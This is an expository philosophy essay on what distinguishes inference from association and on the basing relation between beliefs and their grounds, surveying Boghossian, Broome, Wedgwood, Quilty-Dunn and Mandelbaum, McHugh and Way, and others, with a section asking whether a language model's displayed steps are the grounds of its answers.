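# When a Sequence of Steps Counts as Reasoning

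## How reasoning differs from association and from argument

Reasoning, or inference, is the activity of coming to hold one thing on the strength of others. Logicians study which conclusions follow from which premises, and psychologists study how well people draw them. A more basic question belongs to the philosophy of mind and to epistemology, the theory of knowledge: what does a person do, in inferring one thing from another, beyond having the one thought and then the other? The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, thought his colleagues had neglected the question, and he approached it through a deliberately simple case. A man wakes up and remembers that it rained in the night. He puts this together with something he already knows, and draws a conclusion:

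1. It rained in the night.
2. If it rained in the night, the streets are wet.
3. So the streets are wet.

Then he chooses his shoes accordingly.

The man inferred (3) from (1) and (2), whereas thoughts often follow one another without any inference. Blake-Turner (2020), in *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference*, illustrates the difference with two characters from the Harry Potter novels. In his example, Harry is a renowned gourmet, and Hermione and Ron both believe that whatever he recommends is delicious and that he recommends burritos. Hermione infers that burritos are delicious. Ron comes to believe it too, but only because his first two beliefs remind him of a new burrito place, whose heavy advertising persuades him. Blake-Turner classes this as musing, or "mental jogging", a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Broome. Hermione's step can justify her belief about burritos, but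 Ron's does nothing to justify his, although he may have good evidence from elsewhere, such as a long history of eating delicious burritos.

Philosophers call states like these attitudes. An attitude is a mental state directed at a content, which is what the person believes, hopes, intends or supposes. The man in the rain case believes that it rained, while his neighbour may only hope that it did. These are different attitudes with the same content. Boghossian considers only reasoning with beliefs, though people also reason from suppositions and towards intentions.

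### The same argument, with and without an inference

Hermione and Ron start from the same beliefs and end with the same belief. The contents of those beliefs, written down in order, form the same valid argument for both of them, one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, so the argument can't be what distinguishes them. An argument in this sense, which Boghossian (2019) sets aside at the start of *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, is a set of propositions with some marked as premises and one as the conclusion. It can exist without anyone thinking it through, whereas an inference is a psychological event that requires someone to make it.

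An argument also doesn't settle what to believe. Suppose the man looks out of the window and the streets are dry. The argument from (1) and (2) to (3) is still valid, but the sensible response is to give up (1) or (2). Giving one of them up would also be reasoning. Boghossian borrows Gilbert Harman's phrase "reasoned change in view", which covers dropping old beliefs as well as adding new ones.

Ron's route to his conclusion is roundabout, but even when one thought directly causes another, the sequence may not be an inference. Boghossian gives the example of a habitual depressive. Whenever this man thinks that he is having so much fun, he goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, and because of what it is about, but he does not infer the second from the first.

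A step can be reasoning even when the premises do not support the conclusion. Suppose someone knows that a coin is fair, sees it land heads five times in a row, and concludes that the next toss will be tails. The earlier tosses do not affect the next one, so they give the conclusion no support (this mistake is known as the gambler's fallacy), but the person has still reasoned to it. As Boghossian remarks, the step can be criticized as bad reasoning only because it is reasoning. If the run of heads had merely made the person think of tails, there would be nothing to correct. Support therefore cannot be what distinguishes reasoning from association, even though rain is evidence of wet streets and one man's fun is no evidence of suffering.

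Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, also defend the point that a bad inference is still an inference, because an argument about machine thought depends on it. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as incorrect still accepts that the pupil made one, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick. They also find that the claim holds on theories of inference that agree on little else. On Cameron Buckner's theory, the most permissive of these, even a lioness can infer. She has learned that giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed are safe to attack, and she classes a new situation with the earlier ones. If last night's storm left the sand slightly too thin to hold a giraffe's legs, the giraffe kicks her in the head, but she has still made an inference.

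Gottlieb and colleagues adopt a simple standard for good inference from Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang: the beliefs that serve as premises must entail the conclusion (guarantee its truth) or confirm it (make it more likely). The rain inference meets this standard, but the coin inference does not, because five heads in a row neither guarantee tails on the next toss nor make it more likely. What Ron believes at the start also entails what he believes at the end, yet his musing is not an inference. Support between the contents of beliefs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for inference. Boghossian proposes that the missing element is the thinker's taking the premises to support the conclusion, but this remains in dispute.

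### Whose step it is, and what it rests on

Boghossian wants an account of inference to make sense of, among other things, holding people responsible for how they reason. He therefore confines the subject to what he calls person-level reasoning, which the person does and can answer for, and excludes processes that go on in some part of the person. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz described the visual system as making unconscious inferences, and psychologists have talked that way ever since. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Nobody is at fault for how the lines look, but someone who knows about the illusion and still insists that one line is longer is at fault, because that judgement is their own.

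Person-level reasoning need not be slow or effortful. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is effortful and deliberate. The rain inference fits neither description well because it takes no effort, but the man seems to do it rather than have it happen to him. Boghossian calls it "System 1.5".

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum draw the boundary elsewhere. In *Non-Inferential Transitions*, they hold that most inference is unconscious and that it can operate on representations inside a subsystem. For them, a step is inference if it follows a logical rule because of the structure of the thoughts. Boghossian does not mind if others call Helmholtz's processes inference, as long as they don't neglect the question of responsibility. That is reasonable, but a capacity can still involve inference somewhere in its workings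 without the whole system having inferred anything, as Gottlieb and colleagues caution about machines.

Having a good reason for a belief also differs from holding the belief for that reason. Blake-Turner gives the example of someone whose friend is accused of a crime. The person regards both the friendship and the friend's unassailable alibi as giving some support for her innocence, but bases the conclusion that she is innocent only on the alibi.

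Another friend knows about the alibi and would cite it if anyone asked, but believes in her innocence out of loyalty and would do so even without the alibi. This second friend has an excellent reason for the belief but does not hold it for that reason. Philosophers say that the belief is not based on the alibi, though they disagree about what makes a belief based on a reason. An observer who heard only what the two friends said in her defence could not tell them apart.

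### Association, and what it takes to break one

What the depressive does is usually called association. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*, philosophers first used association to explain the order in which conscious thoughts occur, a problem that already interested Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century. In the modern version, two mental states are associated when having one tends to bring on the other with no rule or further thought in between, as "salt" brings on "pepper". The link is not a claim about the world, so a person in whom "toucan" brings on "green" has not thereby thought that toucans are green.

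Association can link whole thoughts as well as single ideas. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, imagines that he has usually gone to the pub at ten in the evening. In time, the thought that it is ten o'clock may bring on the thought that he should go to the pub, with nothing else connecting the two. Written down, the pair would look much like an inference with an unstated premise, so a reader cannot tell from the form of the thoughts whether association or inference joins them.

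On a widely used view, the way a mental link can be undone shows whether it is associative or based on reasoning. Mandelbaum's best-known illustration is in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, an entry he wrote with Raphaël Millière. Someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian dish of dried fish treated with lye, and vomits. From then on, its smell and taste bring on nausea, even if the person learns that somebody had poisoned the fish and that lutefisk itself was not to blame. *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics*, a review of studies, describes a similar effect. Children who ate an unusual flavour of ice cream shortly before chemotherapy of a kind that upsets the stomach liked that flavour less when they tried it again two to four weeks later, although the drugs had caused the sickness.

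Two procedures, extinction and counterconditioning, can weaken an association. In extinction, one of the paired things repeatedly appears without the other. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell because food always came with it gradually stops salivating when it keeps hearing the bell without food. Counterconditioning applies when something is associated with a valence, meaning a positive or negative charge, and it pairs that thing with the opposite valence. For example, someone who likes ducks repeatedly meets them in unpleasant circumstances. The lutefisk eater could try either procedure, by eating the dish many times without falling ill or by eating it only on very happy occasions.

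On this view, reasons don't change associations. In the encyclopedia entry's example, offering someone $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper doesn't break the association. Good advice doesn't stop Mandelbaum from thinking about beer at ten o'clock, though it may make him feel bad about it. By contrast, information is enough to change the beliefs of the man in the rain case, without any training. If he learns that what he heard in the night was a neighbour's sprinkler, he stops believing that it rained and, unless he has other evidence, that the streets are wet.

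This contrast is a little too simple. Psychologists dispute how well extinction works, and it may add a new link over the old one without removing it, since responses that seemed extinct sometimes return. Information can also do more than the lutefisk story suggests. An experiment on conditioned fear, *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, tested what happens when people who have learned to fear a signal are told that nothing unpleasant will follow it any more. Their skin-conductance responses, a measure of sweating, ended at once, but their startle blinks continued, though the instructions helped the blinks to fade. The same conditioning can therefore produce some responses that stop when people are told the threat is gone and others that mostly need retraining.

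A defender of the view can reply that any link that a sentence can change was never purely associative. Mandelbaum argues this way about implicit bias, the prejudice that shows up in quick responses even among people who sincerely reject it. Most psychologists had attributed this bias to association, but Mandelbaum holds that evidence and argument can shift it, and concludes that unconscious beliefs lie behind it. The reply is consistent, but it turns "yields only to extinction and counterconditioning" into a test for classifying links, so defenders can no longer present it as a discovery about links already identified as associations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum themselves treat it as a measure and warn against mistaking it for an account of what association is.

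### Language models and the steps they display

A large language model is a neural network, a very large array of adjustable numbers, that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The numbers are set by training. The network predicts the next token in vast amounts of existing writing, and a procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. Later rounds of training reward responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. Recent models usually write out steps before they give an answer. The network can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can use partial results it has already written, because they become part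 of its input. Models tend to get more hard problems right when they write out steps, and developers now train them to do so, often by rewarding correct final answers.

None of this settles whether such a system reasons. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that calling language models "just next-token predictors" does not show that they fall short of genuine cognition without further justification. The phrase describes how a model produces text, and people also produce speech one word at a time.

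Suppose a user tells a model that it rained last night and asks about the streets. The model displays three lines: it rained, rain makes the streets wet, so the streets are wet. It then answers that they are wet. The three lines are a good argument, but Ron could have written out Harry's recommendation and the verdict on burritos in the same orderly way, and the loyal friend could have set out the alibi without a flaw. The displayed lines therefore raise two questions. The first is what makes a sequence of steps reasoning, in a person or in anything else, given that none of these is enough: the order of the thoughts, a causal link between them, or the support that one content gives another. The second is what would make displayed steps the grounds of an answer, meaning the premises on which it in fact rests, rather than only a sound case for an answer that the model reached in some other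 way.

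## Reasoning as a transition between attitudes

The man in the rain case starts with two beliefs and ends with a third, which he gets from them. On a transition view, reasoning consists in a movement of this kind. Philosophers call the attitudes a person reasons from premise-attitudes, and the attitude the person reasons to the conclusion-attitude. In general form, the view is this:

> A person reasons from a set of premise-attitudes P to a conclusion-attitude k if and only if she has all the attitudes in P, then comes to have k, and her transition from P to k meets a linking condition L.

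Transition views differ over L. The definition leaves out reasoning that ends in giving up an attitude, and *What is Reasoning?* (McHugh and Way 2017) also mostly discusses cases of gaining one.

P and k are attitudes and not just contents, which matters when reasoning involves intentions. In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, John Broome gives the example of someone who intends to attend a conference and believes that she will not attend unless she registers in advance, so she forms the intention to register. If she had merely believed that she would attend, the content would have been the same, but she would have had grounds only to predict that she will register. Broome therefore writes the starting points of reasoning as pairs, such as <I shall attend the conference; intention>, which he calls marked contents.

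*Reasoning in attitudes* (Dietrich and Staras 2022) turns Broome's picture into a small formal model. Let A be the set of all the attitudes a person has. A rule is a pair (P, k). If A contains everything in P but not k, applying the rule changes A into A ∪ {k}. Otherwise A stays the same. In the rain case, P contains the beliefs that it rained and that rain means wet streets, and the rule adds k, the belief that the streets are wet. But a blow to the head that happened to cause this belief would change A in the same way. The difference between reasoning and the blow must therefore lie in how the change came about, which L accounts for.

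### Causes, and causes that make a step rational

The simplest linking condition is that having the attitudes in P causes the person to have k. This excludes the blow to the head and thoughts that merely follow one another, but it still admits far too many cases. In *Responses*, Broome describes someone who notices the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop. Her belief about the sun makes her remember that a building once stood on that hill, which she had entirely forgotten. One belief has caused another, but she remembered that the building was there rather than inferring it. Ron's musing about burritos also meets the causal condition.

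It does not help much to add that the first thought must cause the second because of what the first is about, since Boghossian's depressive also meets that condition. Shea concludes from the depressive's case that inference must have some further ingredient. Every causal account also needs a way to exclude deviant causal chains, in which a reason causes a belief by the wrong route.

Ralph Wedgwood accepts that reasoning is a causal process but sets a stricter condition on the cause. In *The normative force of reasoning* (2006), he proposes that a person who forms a belief through reasoning does so in direct response to the fact that her existing mental states rationalize forming it, meaning that they make it rational. This condition gives the right result in all three examples. The man's beliefs about the rain make it rational for him to believe that the streets are wet, and he comes to believe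 it in response to that fact. The belief about the sunset does not make a belief about a building rational. Ron's case is harder because his beliefs do make it rational to think that burritos are delicious, but he responds to the advertising and not to that fact.

Wedgwood's account has trouble with bad reasoning. McHugh and Way imagine someone who believes that if Jane had a beer, there are none left. She finds that there are none left and concludes that Jane had a beer. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since someone else may have drunk the last one. On Wedgwood's account, her premises give her nothing to respond to, so she has not reasoned, which seems wrong. A defender might answer that finding no beer left gives the conclusion a little support, which is enough. But this answer does not cover the gambler who expected tails, who had no support at all.

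Wedgwood saw the difficulty. He offers his account as one of rational reasoning and suggests that fallacious reasoning is somehow parasitic on it. McHugh and Way object that he never explains how, and they consider a possible repair, on which good reasoners respond to real reasons and bad reasoners respond to what they mistakenly take to be reasons. Reasoning would then be forming attitudes for real or apparent reasons, which philosophers find as hard to explain as reasoning itself. A brain haemorrhage might leave someone with a compulsion to form beliefs whenever she takes herself to have a reason for them, but she would not thereby hold those beliefs for those reasons. Changing "takes to be a reason" to "treats as a reason" seems to make the account circular, since treating something as a reason looks very much like reasoning from it. McHugh and Way leave open that a better repair exists.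 Until someone finds one, it seems fairest to read Wedgwood as describing what happens when reasoning goes well.

### Following a rule

The person who works out correctly that the streets are wet and the person who wrongly concludes that Jane had a beer do have something in common. Each goes by a pattern that would apply just as well to other subjects. Broome's account builds on this. His example is someone who believes that if platypuses lay eggs they are not mammals, and who then sees a platypus laying an egg. The two beliefs cause her to believe that platypuses are not mammals. (Platypuses are in fact egg-laying mammals, so her reasoning is fine but one of her premises is false.)

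For this causal process to be reasoning of the conscious kind that interests Broome, she must be conscious of the contents of her beliefs and operate on those contents by following a rule. The contents are what her thoughts mean, not symbols for them. The content "platypuses lay eggs" is the "if" part of her conditional belief, so she applies the rule "from p and (if p then q), derive q", known as modus ponens, and comes to believe the "then" part. She need not be able to state the rule, just as people compose grammatical sentences without knowing the grammar they follow. Someone who follows a bad rule, such as "from q and (if p then q), derive p", reasons incorrectly but still reasons. Broome can therefore count the fallacy about Jane's beer as reasoning while excluding the hilltop memory, which nobody derived from the sunset.

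This account depends heavily on what it is to follow a rule. Broome explains rule-following through dispositions. It cannot consist in intending to obey the rule and then working out what that requires, because the working out would be more reasoning. He develops his explanation with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil asked for 1000 + 2 answers 1004. The pupil might be picking a number at random. Or he might think that arithmetic settles the matter and that he has the right answer, in which case the answer "seems right" to him. He then accepts that there are wrong answers, that his could be one of them, and that it would make sense to check.

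If whatever seemed right to the pupil were right, though, he would have no standard to go by. Broome finds the standard in what he calls a steady disposition. Someone adding a long column of figures makes mistakes, but if she repeated the sum several times, one answer would probably come up more often than the others. That answer is what her rule requires, as she understands it, even if she gets a different one on a particular attempt. The pupil may be correctly applying a deviant rule of his own, and Broome still counts that as following a rule.

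Boghossian does not think that a disposition can guide anyone. A disposition explains why the pupil says 1004, but Boghossian wants a state that captures which rule the thinker has in mind and directs him to the answer. Broome replies that the steady disposition is that state, and that nothing explains people's behaviour except their circumstances and causal dispositions. Boghossian concludes instead that rule-following is basic, meaning that people can do it but what it consists in cannot be explained in other terms. On his version, L is met when the thinker follows a rule of inference, with "follows" left unanalysed. This excludes Helmholtz's unconscious processes in vision, and also the depressive if he is following no rule.

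The drawback is that the account doesn't help with disputed cases. If two people disagree about whether the depressive follows some rule of his own, a primitive notion of following gives them nothing further to look for. Boghossian admits a larger problem, which is that inference may turn out to be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness is. He is led to this position partly by his requirement that a reasoner take her premises to support her conclusion. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's paper, agrees that moving the processes of inference below the level of the person doesn't help if this requirement stands, but he thinks the right response is to drop it. Anyone who agrees with Wright has less reason to accept a primitive notion of following.

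### Rules built into the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who count many unconscious steps as inference, offer a different way for a rule to govern a step. In *Inferential Transitions* (2017), they define a bare inferential transition. A transition from mental state A to mental state B is inferential in this sense if and only if:

- A and B are discursive, which means that they are built out of parts in the way a sentence is built out of words;
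- the thinker's mental architecture has a rule built into it such that A satisfies the rule's "if" part because of A's structure, and B satisfies its "then" part because of B's structure;
- no intervening factor is responsible for the transition from A to B.

The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" has a correct division into parts: "bananas", "are" and "often yellow". A photograph of a yellow banana has no correct division, because any piece of it shows part of the scene. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume that thoughts have parts in the way the sentence does. The structure that the rule responds to includes logical words such as "if" and "not", but nothing else about what the thoughts mean.

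A rule is built into the architecture when a thought that fits its "if" part leads, other things being equal, to a thought that fits its "then" part. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule. This transition can fail only because of interference from outside the system's normal working, such as memory limits or brain damage. Merely wanting the conclusion to be false does not stop the rule from operating. Having the rule is also different from usually conforming to it, since a mind under constant interference could have modus ponens built in but rarely act on it.

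The rain inference shows how the conditions work together. Here A is a pair of sentence-like thoughts, "it rained last night" and "if it rained last night, the streets are wet". The first thought matches the "if" clause of the second, so the pair has the form P, if P then Q, and would have it whatever P and Q were about. The modus ponens rule takes any pair of that form to Q, which here is "the streets are wet". If the rule produced this thought, rather than a knock on the head at the same moment, the man has made a bare inferential transition.

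Suppose a psychology experiment conditions someone so that thinking that Donald Trump is the American president always makes them think that the sun will one day explode. These thoughts are as sentence-like as the thoughts about rain, but the link between them is an association produced by conditioning and doesn't follow a rule about their structure. If it did, every thought with the same structure as the first, such as the thought that Paris is the French capital, would also bring on a thought about some future event.

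The condition about structure also excludes some steps that look more like reasoning. An engineer might build a system with a fixed routine that goes straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". The system follows a rule, but the rule is about rain and not about logical form, so the step isn't an inference. The step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" seems harder to classify, because the conclusion must be true if the premise is, but their structures don't guarantee this. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that people infer here only when they also have the thought that whatever is red is coloured, which turns the step into modus ponens. Otherwise the step is an association, which predicts that extinction should be able to weaken it. Many people will feel, however, that they can see directly that red things are coloured.

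Some evidence suggests that minds have such rules. In a 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that nobody consciously saw it, and this made q easier to process. Flashing q did not make p easier to process. An ordinary association tends to work in both directions, so the asymmetry suggests sensitivity to logical form. But processing q more quickly does not amount to coming to believe it.

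Bare transitions include many cases that Broome and Boghossian leave out. A student who has gone through a brutal initiation often likes his fraternity more than someone who joined without one does. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by an unconscious inference: he would be stupid to suffer that much for a mediocre group, he is not stupid, so the group must be excellent. If he had merely associated the fraternity with his suffering, he should have come to like it less. Broome need not deny this, since he discusses only conscious reasoning and allows that there may be an unconscious kind. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do not say whether such steps justify anything, and they leave open whether the thinker or some system inside the thinker follows the rule.

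Bad reasoning is a problem for this account too, though a less serious one than for Wedgwood's. The built-in logic need not be valid, so a person whose mental architecture contained a fallacious rule would still be inferring when she followed it. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat misinference as a performance error, which happens when another system or a lower-level fault interrupts the normal working of the mind, and their definition rules out such intervening factors. The person who concludes that Jane had a beer therefore either has a fallacious rule built into her mind or has not made a bare inferential transition at all, and neither description is obviously true of someone who was simply careless.

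Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add a second notion, the rich inferential transition, which is a bare inferential transition that the thinker is disposed to endorse. They imagine a logician who holds a radical theory on which modus ponens is invalid. The rule is still built into her mind, so she goes from "apples are red" and "if something is red, it is coloured" to "apples are coloured" like everyone else, but she would reject the step. Most people would endorse it, which means that they are disposed to think, consciously or not, "apples are red, therefore they are coloured". This thought differs from "if apples are red, they are coloured" because it commits the thinker to the premise and the conclusion as well as to the link between them.

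This distinguishes the logician from other people, but the architecture produces the conclusion in both cases. Most people would add the endorsement, and she would withhold it. A rich transition therefore won't satisfy anyone who thinks that a reasoner draws the conclusion because she sees the premises as supporting it, since the endorsement is added to the transition and doesn't explain why she draws the conclusion.

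### Reasoning as aiming to get things right

McHugh and Way accept that reasoning involves following rules, but they deny that following a rule for changing one's attitudes is enough. Broome had discussed an odd rule by which a person who believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the snow will melt, comes to believe that she hears trumpets. He insisted that someone who derived the conclusion by this rule would be reasoning. McHugh and Way reply that a person could follow the rule while knowing that the weather has nothing to do with trumpets. Among the rules they add is one that someone terrified of spiders might adopt, which is to drop any attitude towards the proposition that there is a spider around. She would be following a rule that operates on attitudes, but to manage her fear rather than to reason about spiders.

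Broome could answer with a suggestion from *Responses*, that the disposition to derive a conclusion from some premises may itself amount to an implicit belief that they imply it. The person who hears trumpets would then hold conflicting beliefs about the weather, which is odd but possible. McHugh and Way reject the suggestion because being disposed to move from one belief to another is not the same as regarding the first as evidence for the second. Broome offers it only as a concession, and it does not help with the spider case, where the person reaches no conclusion that premises could imply.

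According to McHugh and Way, these odd rule-followers lack the aim that makes an activity reasoning. Some kinds of thing have a point that determines what counts as a good one. Knives are for cutting, so a good knife cuts well. McHugh and Way think that reasoning is such a kind and that its point is to get fitting attitudes, that is, to get things right. A belief is fitting when it is true, and an intention is fitting when what the person intends is worth choosing. For example, it is fitting to intend to phone one's mother on her birthday, but not to intend to murder everyone.

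McHugh and Way hold that someone counts as reasoning only if the aim of reasoning guides them, just as nobody counts as building a house unless guided by the aim of providing shelter. Chess doesn't have this requirement. Its point is to checkmate the opponent, but a father who lets his daughter win is still playing chess. McHugh and Way's version of L is, roughly, that the person follows rules in revising her attitudes and that the aim of getting fitting attitudes regulates what she does.

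On this account, the person who is wrong about Jane's beer is reasoning, because she is trying to find out what happened, though she does it badly. The person who is afraid of spiders is not. Whether the trumpets case counts depends on whether the person is trying to get at the truth or, say, joking. The account covers practical reasoning without adjustment, and it also covers some steps from perception to belief. Someone who sees that a thing looks red and consciously concludes that it is red has reasoned, on this account, if the aim of truth guided her. Many philosophers reserve the word "inference" for steps that start from beliefs, but McHugh and Way are content to count these steps from perception as reasoning.

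The account may seem circular, because pursuing an aim usually involves reasoning about how to achieve it. McHugh and Way answer that people can be sensitive to whether a way of thinking leads to truth without having a belief about whether it does. They show this sensitivity by stopping when the way of thinking would lead them astray. A person who normally believes what others tell her will not believe Joe if she knows that he is a liar. Someone who finds that his beliefs lead to an absurd conclusion gives up one of them instead of accepting the conclusion. A person who realizes that affirming the consequent is a fallacy does not keep doing it while she has that in mind. By contrast, the depressive's gloomy thought would probably keep coming even if he saw clearly that his own fun was no evidence for it.

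Reasoning from a supposition is a harder case. Someone may suppose that Jane had a beer and work out that there are none left and that Jeremy will be upset, without ever believing any of it. McHugh and Way say that these steps should be assessed against the supposed situation, and that the reasoning still ultimately aims at a true belief, here that if Jane had a beer, Jeremy will be upset. They admit that a full reply would need a theory of supposing, which they only sketch.

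A more recent criticism concerns their account of good reasoning. The core of that account is that a pattern of reasoning is good if it preserves fittingness, meaning that, other things being equal, the conclusion-attitude is fitting when the premise-attitudes are. This standard rightly doesn't depend on whether the starting points are any good. McHugh (2024) observes in *Norms of Reasoning* that two people may start from equally wicked intentions and equally stupid beliefs, and one may still reason well from them while the other reasons badly. But Blake-Turner (2025) objects in *Good Reason for Good Reasoning* that a pattern can preserve fittingness even when the step from premise to conclusion is bad. For example, someone might go from the belief that cows moo to the belief that 79 is prime. Since 79 is necessarily prime, the conclusion is true whenever the premise is, so the pattern preserves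 fittingness. But the reasoning is terrible, because whether cows moo has no bearing on whether 79 is prime.

McHugh and Way noted in their first paper that not every rule that preserves fittingness is a good one, and in a later book they required that people be able to follow a good pattern competently. Blake-Turner argues that whether a pattern is good shouldn't depend on whether people can follow it. The requirement disqualifies steps that are valid but far from obvious, such as going straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem. And if some strange creature could competently follow the pattern from cows to prime numbers, that wouldn't make the pattern any better. He proposes that a pattern is good when the premises, if true and not undermined by anything else, give sufficient reason for the conclusion.

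The objection weakens McHugh and Way's claim that the aim of reasoning explains what makes reasoning good. The person who goes from cows to 79 could aim at true beliefs, start from a true belief and be certain to arrive at another, and still reason badly. Her mistake is to treat cows as a reason to believe something about 79, and the aim of getting things right doesn't account for that mistake because it concerns where she ends up. McHugh and Way can still give the natural verdict that she is reasoning, but badly, if she is trying to get things right.

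## Basing a belief on premises

The person who goes from cows to 79 reasons badly, but her belief about cows is still the ground on which she believes that 79 is prime. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the grounds on which a person holds it the basing relation, and each linking condition L is a different attempt to capture it.

In *Basing is Conjuring*, Neta distinguishes grounds from other things that people call reasons. In one example, So-Hyun sees a hairless dog and recalls that hairless dogs that look like that are usually Chinese Cresteds, just as her friend Adede points at it and calls it one. Both the recollection and Adede's word are good reasons for So-Hyun to believe that the dog is a Chinese Crested, since Adede is trustworthy about dogs and So-Hyun has evidence that she is. But So-Hyun doesn't trust Adede. She holds the belief only because of what she recalls,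 so only the recollection is her ground.

Adede's remark still helps explain the belief, because So-Hyun would not have noticed the dog, or remembered what the breed looks like, if Adede hadn't pointed and used the phrase. Neta therefore distinguishes a reason to believe something, a reason why someone believes it, and a reason for which she believes it. Adede's remark is a reason to believe that the dog is a Chinese Crested and also a reason why So-Hyun believes it, but it is not the reason for which she believes it.

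Whether a belief is justified depends on its grounds. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, imagines a juror who has excellent evidence from the trial that the defendant is guilty, but who believes it because a coin came up heads. The evidence would justify her belief if she based it on that evidence, but she doesn't. Even good grounds may not be enough. Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, cite another of Turri's jurors, who does reason from good evidence to a guilty verdict, but only because she takes the tea leaves to show that this evidence points to guilt.

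### Why a cause is not enough

The obvious answer is that So-Hyun's ground is the reason that produced or sustains her belief. Donald Davidson popularized this kind of answer for actions in 1963. Blake-Turner, in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, gives the example of someone who has several good reasons to take an umbrella. It is raining, the umbrella complements his outfit, and it makes a decent walking stick. If he takes it only because it complements his outfit, the natural explanation is that only this reason moved him. Turri argues similarly about belief. If the eyewitness testimony made no difference to whether, or how strongly, the juror believes the defendant is guilty, it was not her reason. Causes make a difference to their effects, and Turri finds no non-causal theory that explains why grounds make a difference to beliefs, though he admits that someone might devise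 one.

In *Believing for Reasons*, Jewell (2015) shows that a cause of a belief need not be a ground for it. During a rainstorm he heard thunder and concluded that there was lightning outside. The thunder was his ground. Suppose instead that the thunder makes him nervous, his nervousness makes him trip, and tripping makes him look up and see lightning. His belief about thunder has again caused his belief about lightning, but this time his ground is what he sees.

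In both versions, the two beliefs have the same contents, and thunder is excellent evidence of lightning. So one belief can cause and support another without the second being based on the first. The versions differ in what he should believe if he learns that the noise came from a passing lorry. In the ordinary version, he should stop believing that there was lightning, unless he has other evidence. In the version where he trips, he can keep that belief because he saw the flash.

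The causal chain that runs through the stumble is deviant. Anyone who thinks that grounds are causes has to say what makes a chain non-deviant. Saying that the reason must cause the belief "in the right way" does not help if the right way is just whatever way amounts to basing. Excluding stumbles is not enough either, because other things can also make a chain deviant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* lists glitches in the brain, wandering thoughts, wishful thinking and strong emotions among them.

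### Repairs to the causal theory

Kevin McCain addresses this problem by requiring that a ground be a direct cause of the belief. Roughly, X is a direct cause of Y if changing X would change Y even when everything else that affects Y stays the same. This handles the stumble case because, as long as Jewell still sees the flash, changing his belief about thunder would not change his belief about lightning.

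The requirement that grounds be direct causes has an awkward consequence for longer reasoning. Suppose Sally infers q from p and "if p then q", and then infers t from q and "if q then t". Her belief that p does not directly cause her belief that t, so on McCain's theory it is not one of her grounds for t. McCain replies that her belief that t still depends on her belief that p, without being based on it.

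A more serious difficulty is that direct causes can be deviant too. Jewell describes Margo, whose brain lesion has no noticeable effects except that one day her belief that her coffee is bitter directly causes her to believe that Vincent Gallo loves shellfish. No other event in her mental life comes between the two beliefs, but the first is not her ground for the second. According to Jewell, McCain seems to accept that such cases count as basing. Turri, who gives a similar example, does not accept this.

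What happens to Margo is a freak event, whereas people reason in regular ways. Turri therefore proposes that R is among a person's reasons for a belief if and only if R's causing the belief manifests her cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances, such as taking experience at face value. A thing can behave as its disposition would lead one to expect without manifesting that disposition. In an example that Blake-Turner takes from Ernest Sosa, a fragile vase shatters when it hits the floor, but only because a demon zaps it with a ray at that moment, so the vase has not manifested its fragility.

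A critic may suspect that the difference between manifesting a disposition and merely behaving in accordance with it raises the problem of deviant chains again. Blake-Turner replies that even if it does, the same difference arises for a vase's disposition to break, so Turri's approach at least makes basing part of something more general. But some stable habits of mind are not habits of reasoning. Boghossian's depressive habitually thinks of the world's suffering when he thinks that he is having fun. If these thoughts are beliefs, Turri's condition seems to imply that he bases his belief about the world's suffering on his belief that he is having fun.

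David Armstrong had proposed a stricter condition in 1973, that the disposition must follow a general pattern in which believing that something is F leads the person to believe that it is G. In Jewell's counterexample, Ann has a compulsion to believe that people are her friends whenever she believes something bad about them. She hates the compulsion but can't change it. Coming to believe that her boss, Prabha, is rude makes her believe that Prabha is her friend. The pattern is general, but Prabha's rudeness is not Ann's ground for thinking her a friend.

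Wedgwood's condition excludes Ann, because Prabha's rudeness doesn't make it rational to think her a friend. But the condition also wrongly excludes bad grounds, just as it wrongly excludes bad reasoning. The juror bases a guilty verdict on the coin, even though the coin is a terrible ground for it.

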